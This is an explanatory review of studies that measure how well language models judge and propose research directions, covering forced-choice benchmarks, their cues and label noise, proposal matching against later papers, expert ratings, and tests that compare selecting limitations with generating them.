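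To check other explanations, Tong and colleagues built one set of pairs from papers linked to the same faculty member and another from papers on closely matched topics. Training improved both Qwen3 models on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so famous authors and fashionable topics do not account for all of the gain. When the team replaced citations with other measures, the trained Qwen3-30B picked the paper with the better review scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 88.5% of the time, and the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time.

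The conference result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are bad at predicting what experts like, because reviewers are also experts and the trained judge matched their preferences far more often than Fable 5 matched the safety researchers'. Several differences could explain this gap. The conference papers were finished work, their quality probably varied more than that of the filtered safety proposals, and the judge had trained on many related pairs.

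Trehan and Chopra object to using citations as a label because they reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of the venue, and professional networks. Citations also take years to accumulate. Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers attract few citations at first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses benchmark results instead of popularity. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas come from 724 public leaderboards, and the reference option in each pair is the idea that did better on the benchmark. This label is objective, but it only works for ideas whose value a leaderboard can measure. It would not cover, for instance, a study that explains why a method works.

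ForeSci treats the direction that later research took as the correct answer. Its 500 tasks are split equally among four types. Models choose the direction most likely to gain momentum, rank a fixed set of research options for a team, pick a conference for a project from five groups of conferences, or name a bottleneck without a list of options. The first three types supply options but also ask for something in the model's own words. A language model drafted the tasks, and human experts checked and revised them. Tian and colleagues scored answers from Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.6 and Gemini-3 by how well they matched papers published after the cut-off.

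These alignment scores ran from 0.59 to 0.66. They include partial credit, so a score of 0.62 does not mean that a model was right 62% of the time. For choosing a direction, the score measures how similar the model's claims are in meaning to the target, so an answer in the right general area earns some credit. For ranking, the score averages three checks: whether the top option is right, whether each option is in the right position, and whether each pair of options is in the right order. An option in the wrong position still earns half a point on the second check. A random ranking of four options would therefore average about 0.46.

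Tian and colleagues also compared the models with agents that searched the supplied literature before answering. On average, the agents scored only 0.02 higher than the models alone on alignment and 0.05 higher on estimated persuasiveness to human reviewers. One agent, built on Qwen3-235B, ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (systems with a body, such as robots) last because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked it first for nearly the same reason, because poor evaluation was holding the field back. The agent's answer scored 0.89 for how well its evidence supported its reasoning and 0.20 for alignment. The evidence was relevant, but it supported either ranking, depending on whether a team should avoid a gap in the tools or fill it.

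A model also needs to know which standard to apply. In the safety test, Fable 5 scored 46% without the written guidelines the researchers had used and 60% with them. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 40% to 55%, but GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 46% to 48%. Some errors made without the guidelines may therefore come from uncertainty about what "better" means rather than from a lack of judgement.

### Cues in the options and instructions

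In the next-direction test, the authors' direction resembled the description of their project more closely than the distractor did in 64 of the 80 pairs, according to Trehan and Chopra's comparison of embeddings. A program that always picked the closer option, without any understanding of research, would score 80%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 67.5%. The two scores are directly comparable because the program's choice would not depend on the order of the options.

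The models evidently did not follow this cue consistently. If they had relied on it heavily, their firm choices of the distractor would have clustered in the 16 pairs where the distractor was the closer match. Instead, 77% of those 169 choices fell in pairs where the authors' direction was closer, and such pairs made up 80% of the test. The cue could still have helped with some correct answers. The selection accuracy of 67.5% is also less impressive given that a simple word-matching rule would have done better.

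Position is another cue, and it had a large effect in a pilot with three options. Qwen3 Max picked the authors' direction 25.7% of the time when it came first and 68.6% of the time when it came last. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 42.9% and 71.4%. In the pilot's main run, the authors' direction usually came first, while several models tended to pick the last option, so the models looked worse than they were. The opposite arrangement would have inflated their scores. Trehan and Chopra therefore switched to showing pairs of options in both orders.

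Seeing the question misled the models in the safety test. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it saw the question and 47% when it did not. Hiding the question raised five models' scores by an average of 17 points. The guidelines told both researchers and models to judge a proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the question, but the models often judged the fit anyway. Baig and colleagues found that 42% of the models' explanations for the same-question pairs were based mainly on fit, compared with 5% for pairs that answered different questions. With so few pairs, the exact figures are uncertain, but scores well below 50% suggest that the researchers often preferred the less direct answer.

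With the guidelines already in place, showing models how the researchers had scored other proposals raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models often used these examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could score higher this way without becoming a better judge of research, especially because a single researcher labelled 38 of the 92 pairs.

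### How a forced-choice score can understate judgement

A model might have proposed a better option than any on the list. Suppose the team with the 31% score had to choose between a lower learning rate and more training data. A model that would have proposed re-running the team's old model before doing either must still pick one of the two, and its choice doesn't show that it had a better proposal. ForeSci reduces this problem by accepting several neighbouring directions as correct, an average of 4.4 in each task about choosing a direction. But all of these also come from what the field did later, so a good direction that nobody pursued would still count against the model.

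A milder version arises in the next-direction test. Authors often recommend several directions in one paper, and the test pairs each with a distractor separately, so the reference option in a pair may be the direction the authors cared about least. A model could agree with their main recommendation and still prefer a direction from another project to a minor item on their list.

The label can also be wrong, or at least disputable. One pair concerned a system in which several AI agents share scientific work, and which sends a task to the right agent 90% of the time. Its authors wanted to build custom software for coordinating the agents. Opus 4.5 preferred to make long tasks more reliable first, because ten steps at 90% each would all succeed only about 35% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, but it is a reasonable argument for a choice that was scored as wrong. For 8 of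 the 23 pairs, most human participants in the pilot also preferred the distractor to the authors' choice, including one pair where all five people who answered did so.

When Trehan and Chopra asked Opus 4.5 to predict their choice instead of giving its own, it correctly picked the custom software. They repeated the test with seven models on 157 cases where a model had firmly chosen the distractor. The models switched to the authors' direction in 7% of cases, became inconsistent in 20% and kept the distractor in 73%. Disagreement with a choice the model could predict therefore explains a small part of the misses.

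In the safety test, the effect of wrong labels can be estimated. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that any two researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that p is about 0.87. A perfect judge would score only 87% on this test, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. A model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time, since wrong labels would hide more of its correct answers than its mistakes. Label errors therefore lower a strong judge's score much more than a weak one's, and under these assumptions they cannot explain why models score near chance.

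The actual pattern is similar. Other researchers mostly backed the label on 63 pairs and mostly opposed it on 16. Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs, only four points above its overall score, and Kimi K3 scored 57%. The calculation would understate the problem if researchers tended to make the same mistakes, for example because they shared assumptions about which techniques will work. An analysis of 129 disagreements between researchers attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. Discussion should have corrected many of these mistakes, but a model that knew the literature better than both researchers could still be marked wrong for a correct answer.

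The instructions can also hide a model's ability. The main version of the safety test asked models to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, above Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. With 92 pairs, changes of this size could be partly chance, but they make it risky to conclude from one version that Opus 5 cannot judge proposals.

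Models may also recognise the right qualities but give them too little weight when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five models, in separate questions, which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable (easier to complete) and more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their importance ratings (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings had little relation to the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings matched the researchers' preferences much better (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly affected their own choices. If each novelty rating were a simple vote for one proposal, correlations of that size would mean picking the researchers' favourite in roughly 68 to 76% of pairs. Nobody chose novelty as the deciding criterion in advance, so a new set of proposals might give a lower figure. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's novelty ratings had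 a correlation of 0.36 with the researchers' preferences, while the model scored 48% when asked to choose.

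## Research judgement when the model must propose

Free proposals don't come with a reference option as forced-choice probes do, so researchers need another way to judge them. They have compared models' proposals with the papers a field went on to publish, with follow-ups that any reader might suggest, and with the step a human researcher took next. They have also carried out proposals and examined the results. The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

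### Matching what a field went on to do

Zhong and colleagues tested whether models propose the research that people go on to do. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. Agents based on six language models had at most 20 steps to search one area's papers, read the abstracts and write a proposal. The researchers compared more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

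A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every 2026 paper, a search program found the five most similar proposals, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether any of them agreed with the paper under each heading. Rare agreements count for more. Each heading has the weight

w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree under that heading with at least one of the five most similar other 2026 papers. In automated research, 38.3% of the papers share a motivation with another paper but only 3.0% share a research plan, which gives weights of 1.4 and 5.1. The idea-matching score is the weighted share of a paper's headings that the proposals match, averaged over all the papers.

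By this measure, the 2026 papers match one another at only 10.5 to 13.9%, depending on the area. The proposals reached 18% of this human level on average, and most of their raw scores were between 1 and 5%. A second score compares citations by dividing the number of sources that a proposal and a paper both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. It pairs each document with its closest counterpart. On this score, the proposals reached 26% of the human level.

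The human level comes from matching 2026 papers against one another, not from people doing the agents' task. Researchers writing those papers could read one another's work during the year, whereas the agents could read nothing published after 2025. Each paper also had more than a thousand others to match, but a standard set of proposals contained only 300. In a test of whether the number mattered, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were papers, 3.8 to 17 times the usual number. Matching rose slightly, then levelled off far below the human level, as happens when new proposals resemble the old ones.

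The models that may have seen the answers in training did not do better either. Four of the six models came out in July 2026 or later, so their training data may have included some of the target papers. These four reached 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two models from 2025.

The proposals matched the problems in human papers far more often than they matched the approaches. The table gives the share of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that had a match under each heading when every agent started from an assigned topic.

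| Heading | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

One of the 2026 papers concerns mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many components for each token. Fetching those components from storage is slow on a device with little memory. The paper's method trains the model to keep using components it has used recently. Qwen3.8-27B wrote one proposal that did nearly the same, and another that left the model unchanged and used a prompt's topic to predict which components to fetch early. The second proposal matched the paper's problem and motivation but not its approach or plan, though it might still be a good idea.

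Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. Human papers also share problems more often than approaches, so the models' results have to be compared with the human level. On that comparison, the paper's breakdown by heading supports the conclusion for only one of the two models it covers. Averaged over the four areas and all the ways of instructing the agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 9% of the human level on problems and 5% on approaches, while Llama 4 Scout came closer to the human level on approaches (about 33%) than on problems (about 26%).

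Labels for each document's task and method provide better support. In one condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents doing automated research had assigned topics and could read earlier agents' proposals. Their tasks covered 94.5% of the task labels on human papers, and their methods covered 91.1% of the method labels, but their combinations of task and method covered only 50.4% of the human combinations.

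Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that matching measures agreement with a community, not quality. Matching a weak 2026 paper counts as much as matching an excellent one, and a good direction that nobody took counts as a miss.

### A narrow range of ideas

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that models' proposals do not range widely. Greater variety could have made the proposals valuable even when they did not match published research. The researchers extracted the ideas of 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then each read the titles and abstracts of those works and wrote one new idea. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the human and model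 ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

Between 47.1 and 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model, set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5 to 38.7% of the models' ideas and 5.1% of human ideas. People more often replaced one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated together.

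The researchers measured the overall difference with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and model ideas in category c. It gives the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to reproduce the human mix. For motivations, it ranged from 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.52 for GPT-OSS-120B. For methods, it ranged from 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.39 for GPT-OSS-120B.

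Reasoning before answering narrowed the range of ideas in the two models that Chen and colleagues tested with and without it. The share of ideas that set out to connect lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved both further from the human mix of ideas. Asking a second model may add less variety than one would hope, because when Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash started from the same earlier works, their ideas resembled each other more than either model's resembled the human idea.

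Someone who reads one proposal at a time would not notice any of this. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as less formulaic and slightly more specific than the human ones, although the two distributions were clearly different.

The task itself may encourage models to propose connections. It gave them a handful of papers and asked for gaps across them, whereas the human authors could draw on years of other reading and failed attempts. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings of the instructions, but a short list of papers encourages connections however the request is worded.

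The agents that Zhong and colleagues tested could search tens of thousands of papers, but their proposals also covered a narrow range, though they favoured a different approach. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not assigned a topic, its proposals on automated research had 36 different task labels, compared with 200 for the same number of human papers. Building a benchmark accounted for 27% of the method labels on the proposals and 7% of those on the papers. So the narrow range does not depend on a short reading list, although the preference for connecting things might.

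### Ratings before and after the work is done

To find out whether the proposals were poor or only different, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which was which. Each document received two reviews. The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Proposals | 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 58.2 | 62.5 |
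| Soundness | 38.5 | 49.8 |
| Contribution | 45.3 | 54.0 |
| Feasibility | 63.8 | 75.4 |
| Expected success | 50.4 | 70.7 |
| Overall | 38.5 | 49.5 |

The figures for expected success are scores on a scale, not probabilities. Reviewers picked one of five bands, from a chance below 10% to a chance above 70%, and the researchers spaced the bands evenly along the scale. A score of 50 means the average answer fell in the middle band, a 30 to 50% chance. A score of 71 is just below the score for the next band, a 50 to 70% chance.

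Proposals that matched no human paper scored 26 points below the papers on expected success, while those that did match one scored 15 points below. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. But the comparison favours the papers, because their abstracts could report results and the proposals could not. The reviews were also less blind than intended, since reviewers applied the label "AI-generated" in 86% of reviews of proposals and 39% of reviews of papers.

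The six models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Most were small or cheap, though K2 Horizon is a larger open model. They differed widely, and their idea-matching scores did not predict their proposals' ratings. With no assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout had an average idea-matching score of 3.8%, about three times DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 1.2%. Reviewers gave Llama's proposals an overall rating of 22.5, DeepSeek's 46.9 and the papers 49.5. DeepSeek's proposals scored above the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but reviewers expected them to succeed less often. Vague proposals may match more papers than precise ones do, but nobody has tested this explanation.

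All these ratings are predictions. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared such predictions with how the ideas turned out in practice. Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers on the results. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Blind reviewers scored the projects from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones the same ideas had received before execution.

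| Rating | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The effectiveness rating, for example, fell by 1.88 points for the model's ideas and by 0.05 for the human ones. The human ideas ended up with higher scores, but the final differences were not statistically significant when the comparison used one average score per idea. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the model's ideas were worse.

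Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before it was carried out mostly predicted its score afterwards only weakly. That weakens any conclusion drawn from ratings of untested proposals, including the low expected success in the newer study. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a model from 2026, so the size of the drop may now be different.

### Experiments that start from one paper

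Kanke had agents propose experiments small enough to run, so that the proposals would not go untested. The agents chose their own questions after reading one of seven language-processing papers published in August and September 2026. Each of the six models worked on every paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of four instances: two proposers, a critic and a lead that settled the final list. They proposed 415 experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then wrote the code for each one and ran it on a single graphics processor for at most 45 minutes. All but three of the experiments produced a result.

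Three language models audited the results. They found 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, meaning that a literature search turned up no close earlier work. Most of the others repeated earlier work or had little research value.

To identify obvious ideas, Kanke had each of the six models read only the paper and list ten follow-up experiments. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 44% appeared on at least one of these lists. Three models also classified how each experiment related to the paper, labeling 66% as building on it, 24% as checking one of its claims, and 5% as opening a new direction. Agents often proposed the same experiment. One paper described a faster way of generating text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. All eight agents and teams from the four larger models made checking that argument their first proposal.

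The last column below counts experiments that went beyond the paper and that, according to at least two reviewers, few or none of ten researchers would have listed.

| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | On a list of obvious follow-ups | Beyond the paper and not obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 67% | 27% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 65% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 59% | 23% | 60% |
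| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 53% | 53% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 11% | 47% | 17% |

The four larger models are fairly close in the first column of percentages and far apart in the last. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the three reviewers, but it and GPT-6 Astra also led in the other two reviewers' answers. These two models also set stricter tests. Each agent had to state in advance what result would confirm its hypothesis, and that result occurred in 25% of the two GPT models' sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. However, the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the two Claude models' experiments. A laboratory that wanted a paper checked and extended might reasonably prefer the Claude models.

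Smaller models failed in a different way. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but their results gave clear evidence for or against the hypothesis in only 38% of cases, compared with 74% for Sol.

The agents were not very good at choosing among their own proposals. An agent's top choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the auditors' favourite almost as often, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest. Their top choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new, so by that standard an agent's unaided success rate was about the same as the share of good experiments on its list.

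Models supplied all the labels. Two of the three auditors were also models under test, and the auditors judged an experiment's value after seeing its result. The two models that checked for earlier work often disagreed: one found close earlier work for 28 experiments, the other for 117. The 44% is also hard to interpret alone, because six models with ten suggestions each produce up to 60 follow-ups per paper, and a list that long could include some inventive ideas. A fifth of the experiments in the last column of the table were on one of the lists. Without a human baseline, we don't know how many of a human researcher's five experiments would be on them.

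### The next step in a project under way

Most research decisions come up in the middle of a project, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, tested models on these. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, Anthropic identified 129 moments where the researcher took an unproductive direction before the session recovered. Models read the record up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

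The judge preferred the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. The figure was 64%, or about 83 of the 129 moments, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the two scores were independent, the difference would be about twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real.

The test used only decisions by Anthropic's researchers that had turned out badly, and left out hundreds of others from the same sessions. Almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a step that is known to have wasted time, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like and treats the human step as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time.

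To check whether the judge simply favoured models, the company repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong. This time the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. That figure covers the models in general, not just Mythos Preview. The other 80% were not necessarily mistakes, since a model that proposed the same good step as the researcher would have had little chance of winning.

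How often a model would beat a researcher over a whole project depends on how common each kind of moment is. If a share q of decisions are detours and the rest are strong steps, the two figures imply a rate of

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If detours made up one in five decisions, the model's step would be better 29% of the time. It would be better half the time only if detours made up 68% of decisions. This calculation is rough because it uses the general 20% for Mythos Preview and leaves out decisions where the human step was merely adequate.

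The judge's knowledge of the outcome both helps and harms the test. Suppose a researcher on the team with the 31% score spent two days retraining their model before discovering a fault in the test code. A tested model that proposed re-running the old model would deserve to win. If the fault had been in the new training problems, the same proposal might have lost, although it was just as sensible given what anyone knew at the time. Such luck should partly cancel out over many moments. But nobody carried out the proposed steps, so the judge had to imagine where they would have led.

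Anthropic also supplied the moment of decision, so the test leaves out noticing that a decision is due.

### How much the yardstick matters

Models have done best at proposing research ideas unaided when people had fixed the goal and each idea could be tested quickly. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

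In that project, the agents did not need to know in advance which of their ideas was best, because they could choose largely by score after trying them. In Kanke's study, the agents had to rank their experiments before seeing any results, and their rankings were of little use.

Models do worst at opening new directions, but this may be partly due to how they are assessed. Only 5% of the experiments in Kanke's study opened a new direction, but the agents started from a single paper and could propose only experiments that ran in 45 minutes or less. Human research also stays close to earlier work. On the same matching measure, the 2026 papers on automated research repeated 10.3% of the content of older papers' ideas, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals repeated 4.2 to 6.3%. By that measure, the model's proposals were further from the existing literature, though they covered fewer kinds of task.

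 These percentages are the weighted share of a document's own headings that some older paper already matched.

The choice of models can affect the result as much as the choice of measure. On the seven papers, 13% of the experiments proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, compared with 60% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The 18% that Zhong and colleagues obtained with mostly small models is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models would propose.

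Skill at choosing may not predict these differences either. Claude Fable 5 scored highest when Baig and colleagues had models choose between safety proposals. A later version, Fable 5.1, proposed the smallest share of non-obvious experiments in Kanke's study. The two studies differ in subject, judges and model version, so they cannot show how much a single model's skill at choosing differs from its skill at proposing.

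## Selection and generation measured on the same papers

Zhao and colleagues tested models on both selecting and generating limitations, using the same published papers on language processing. In one task, models picked which of eight candidate limitations later researchers had addressed. In the other, they wrote three limitations of their own. A limitation here is a specific shortcoming that could prompt follow-up work, so it is the starting point of a research idea rather than a full proposal.

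### Targets taken from later papers

The correct answers came from papers that cite the source paper. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, read the abstract and introduction of each citing paper and extracted the shortcomings that its authors gave as reasons for their work. A shortcoming became a target only if it met four conditions:

- The later authors attribute it to the source paper, or to a named family of methods that includes the paper.
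- It is consistent with what the source paper did and claimed.
- It names something concrete, such as a component or an assumption, and does not just call for more experiments.
- The main contribution of the later paper tries to address it.

One source paper describes DoRA, a method for adapting large models efficiently by splitting their weights into a magnitude and a direction. The paper on MAP, a later method, objects that DoRA has no principled reason for defining the direction by normalising each column of weights. That objection is a target for the DoRA paper.

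The test set contains 1,512 papers from 2024 and 2025, with an average of 2.5 targets each. Two annotators checked 400 records from the training and test sets, and 87% met every condition. The targets are less complete than this accuracy suggests, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that their procedure kept 64% of the valid pairs of source and citing papers it retrieved. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) reports that later papers took up about half of proposed future work, and the papers in the test set have had little time to attract follow-ups.

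### Seven false alternatives

Each selection item used the target supported by the most citing papers. The DeepSeek model made the seven distractors by rewriting that target to refer to a different component, mechanism or test condition, so that it was no longer true of the paper. The distractors had to match the target in category, specificity, style and relevance to the paper, and be within three tokens of its length. Zhao and colleagues discarded 27.9% of the rewrites for failing these requirements. They also removed 91 items with more than one acceptable answer, leaving 1,421 items.

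To check for shortcuts, they trained a simple classifier to pick the target from the options without the paper. It was right 13.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 15.6%), compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The wording of the options therefore contained little that this classifier could use, though a fine-tuned language model, like the one Chandak and colleagues used on examination questions, might have found more.

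A bigger problem is that the distractors are false. A model can reject them by reading the paper carefully, without judging which shortcomings are worth pursuing. The generation test requires that judgment, because any paper has many real shortcomings and researchers follow up only a few. Human raters judged 92% of the limitations Qwen3-32B wrote to be true of the paper, but only 61% to be concrete enough to act on. The model's own proposals were thus seldom false, which is the flaw the selection test checks for. Part of the difference between the two tests may be the difference between understanding a paper and predicting what others will do with it.

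### Partial credit for written limitations

The DeepSeek model also compared each written limitation with each target and gave each pair one of four scores. A target might be that a model's attention mechanism needs too much computation on long texts, because the computation grows with the square of the length.

| Written limitation | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not test alternative tokenizers | None | 0 |
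| The model is computationally expensive | Same broad category | 0.2 |
| The attention module scales poorly with length | Same component and aspect | 0.6 |
| Full attention has quadratic cost, which rules out texts beyond 4,000 tokens | Same specific shortcoming | 1.0 |

Each written limitation can count towards only one target, so repeating a point earns nothing. The total for a paper is

graded recall = sum of match scores / number of targets

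If a paper has four targets and a model's three limitations score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, its graded recall is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. A stricter version counts only specific matches and gives 1 / 4 = 0.25. On 600 sampled pairs, human annotators gave the same score as the DeepSeek model 80% of the time and were within one level of it 97% of the time.

### Results for ten models

| Model | Selection accuracy | Graded recall |
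|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.148 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.236 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.301 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.347 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.368 | 0.188 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 0.412 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0.468 | 0.266 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.489 | 0.258 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.512 | 0.271 |

Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, selection accuracy rose from near chance to 0.368, while graded recall stayed between 0.176 and 0.213. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 0.130 in selection accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.076 to 0.185) and a change of −0.005 in graded recall (−0.038 to 0.028). Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at recognising a useful limitation but not at producing one.

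Almost all of the improvement in selection came as models grew to 8 billion parameters. Between 8 and 32 billion, accuracy rose by only 0.016, less than the standard error of the difference if the two scores are independent. Generation did not clearly improve in that range either.

The four older systems also complicate the conclusion because they did better than every Qwen3 model on both tests. Across all ten models, the two scores have a rank correlation of about 0.79, compared with 0.09 among the six Qwen3 models. Size within one family may therefore be a poor guide to what makes a model better at proposing. The systems differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

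The newest models in the table date from April 2025 and the others from November 2023 to March 2024, so the trend is untested on the strongest models of late 2026. The written responses were also limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that newer models do before answering.

Other evidence suggests that proposals improve with model size in some newer families. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models case material with the conclusions removed and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Another language model then compared the hypotheses in pairs. GPT-5.4 ranked far above GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro above DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons measure the judge's preference, not agreement with later research, so preference can rise with model size while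 agreement stays flat.

Working from a single paper may also limit the larger models. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) found that scores for new hypotheses rose with model capability about twice as steeply when models could search the literature as when they were given a fixed set of papers.

### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.512 on selection (accuracy) and 0.271 on generation (graded recall), a difference of 24 points. This difference depends on arbitrary scoring choices. Correcting the selection score for guessing, (0.512 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), lowers it to 0.44 and the difference to 17 points. Counting only specific matches, as graded by a different model, GLM-5.2, lowers the generation score to 0.098 and raises the uncorrected difference to 41 points.

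The two measures also use different units. Selection accuracy counts one choice per paper, while graded recall allows three attempts and gives credit for near misses. A model that matched every target only with criticism as vague as "computationally expensive" would have a graded recall of about 0.2, the same as a model that named a fifth of the targets exactly and missed the rest. The Qwen3 models all scored close to 0.2. Vague criticism alone could account for much of that score, which may have hidden small improvements.

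A comparison item by item avoids some of these problems. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 9,108 papers. The model had to name each paper's authors from memory and also pick them from a list in which a quarter of the names were right. The paper corrects the picking score for guessing and counts the papers whose authors GPT-4o could pick out but not recall. The same count for limitations would show how often a model picks a target limitation that it failed to write itself, although the false distractors would still make picking too easy.

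### What a supplied limitation adds to an idea

If finding the right limitation is what holds models back, giving them one should improve their ideas. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one research idea for each of 200 papers under four conditions. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with one limitation, and nothing else changed. GLM-5.2 then scored each idea against the abstracts of the citing papers. It gave 0 for an unrelated idea, 0.33 for the same general area, 0.67 for the same technical direction, and 1 for the same specific approach.

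| Limitation given to the idea writer | Alignment with later research |
|---|---|
| None | 0.302 |
| Written by untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.348 |
| Written by ActLim-8B, a trained version of Qwen3-8B | 0.480 |
| The target with the most citing papers | 0.556 |

The untrained model's limitation closed 18% of the gap between ideas written with no limitation and ideas written with the true one, and the trained model's closed 70%. Changing the limitation can therefore change an idea a great deal, even when the same model writes it. But even with the true limitation, the average idea fell short of "same technical direction", so giving Llama the problem was not enough for it to produce the approach.

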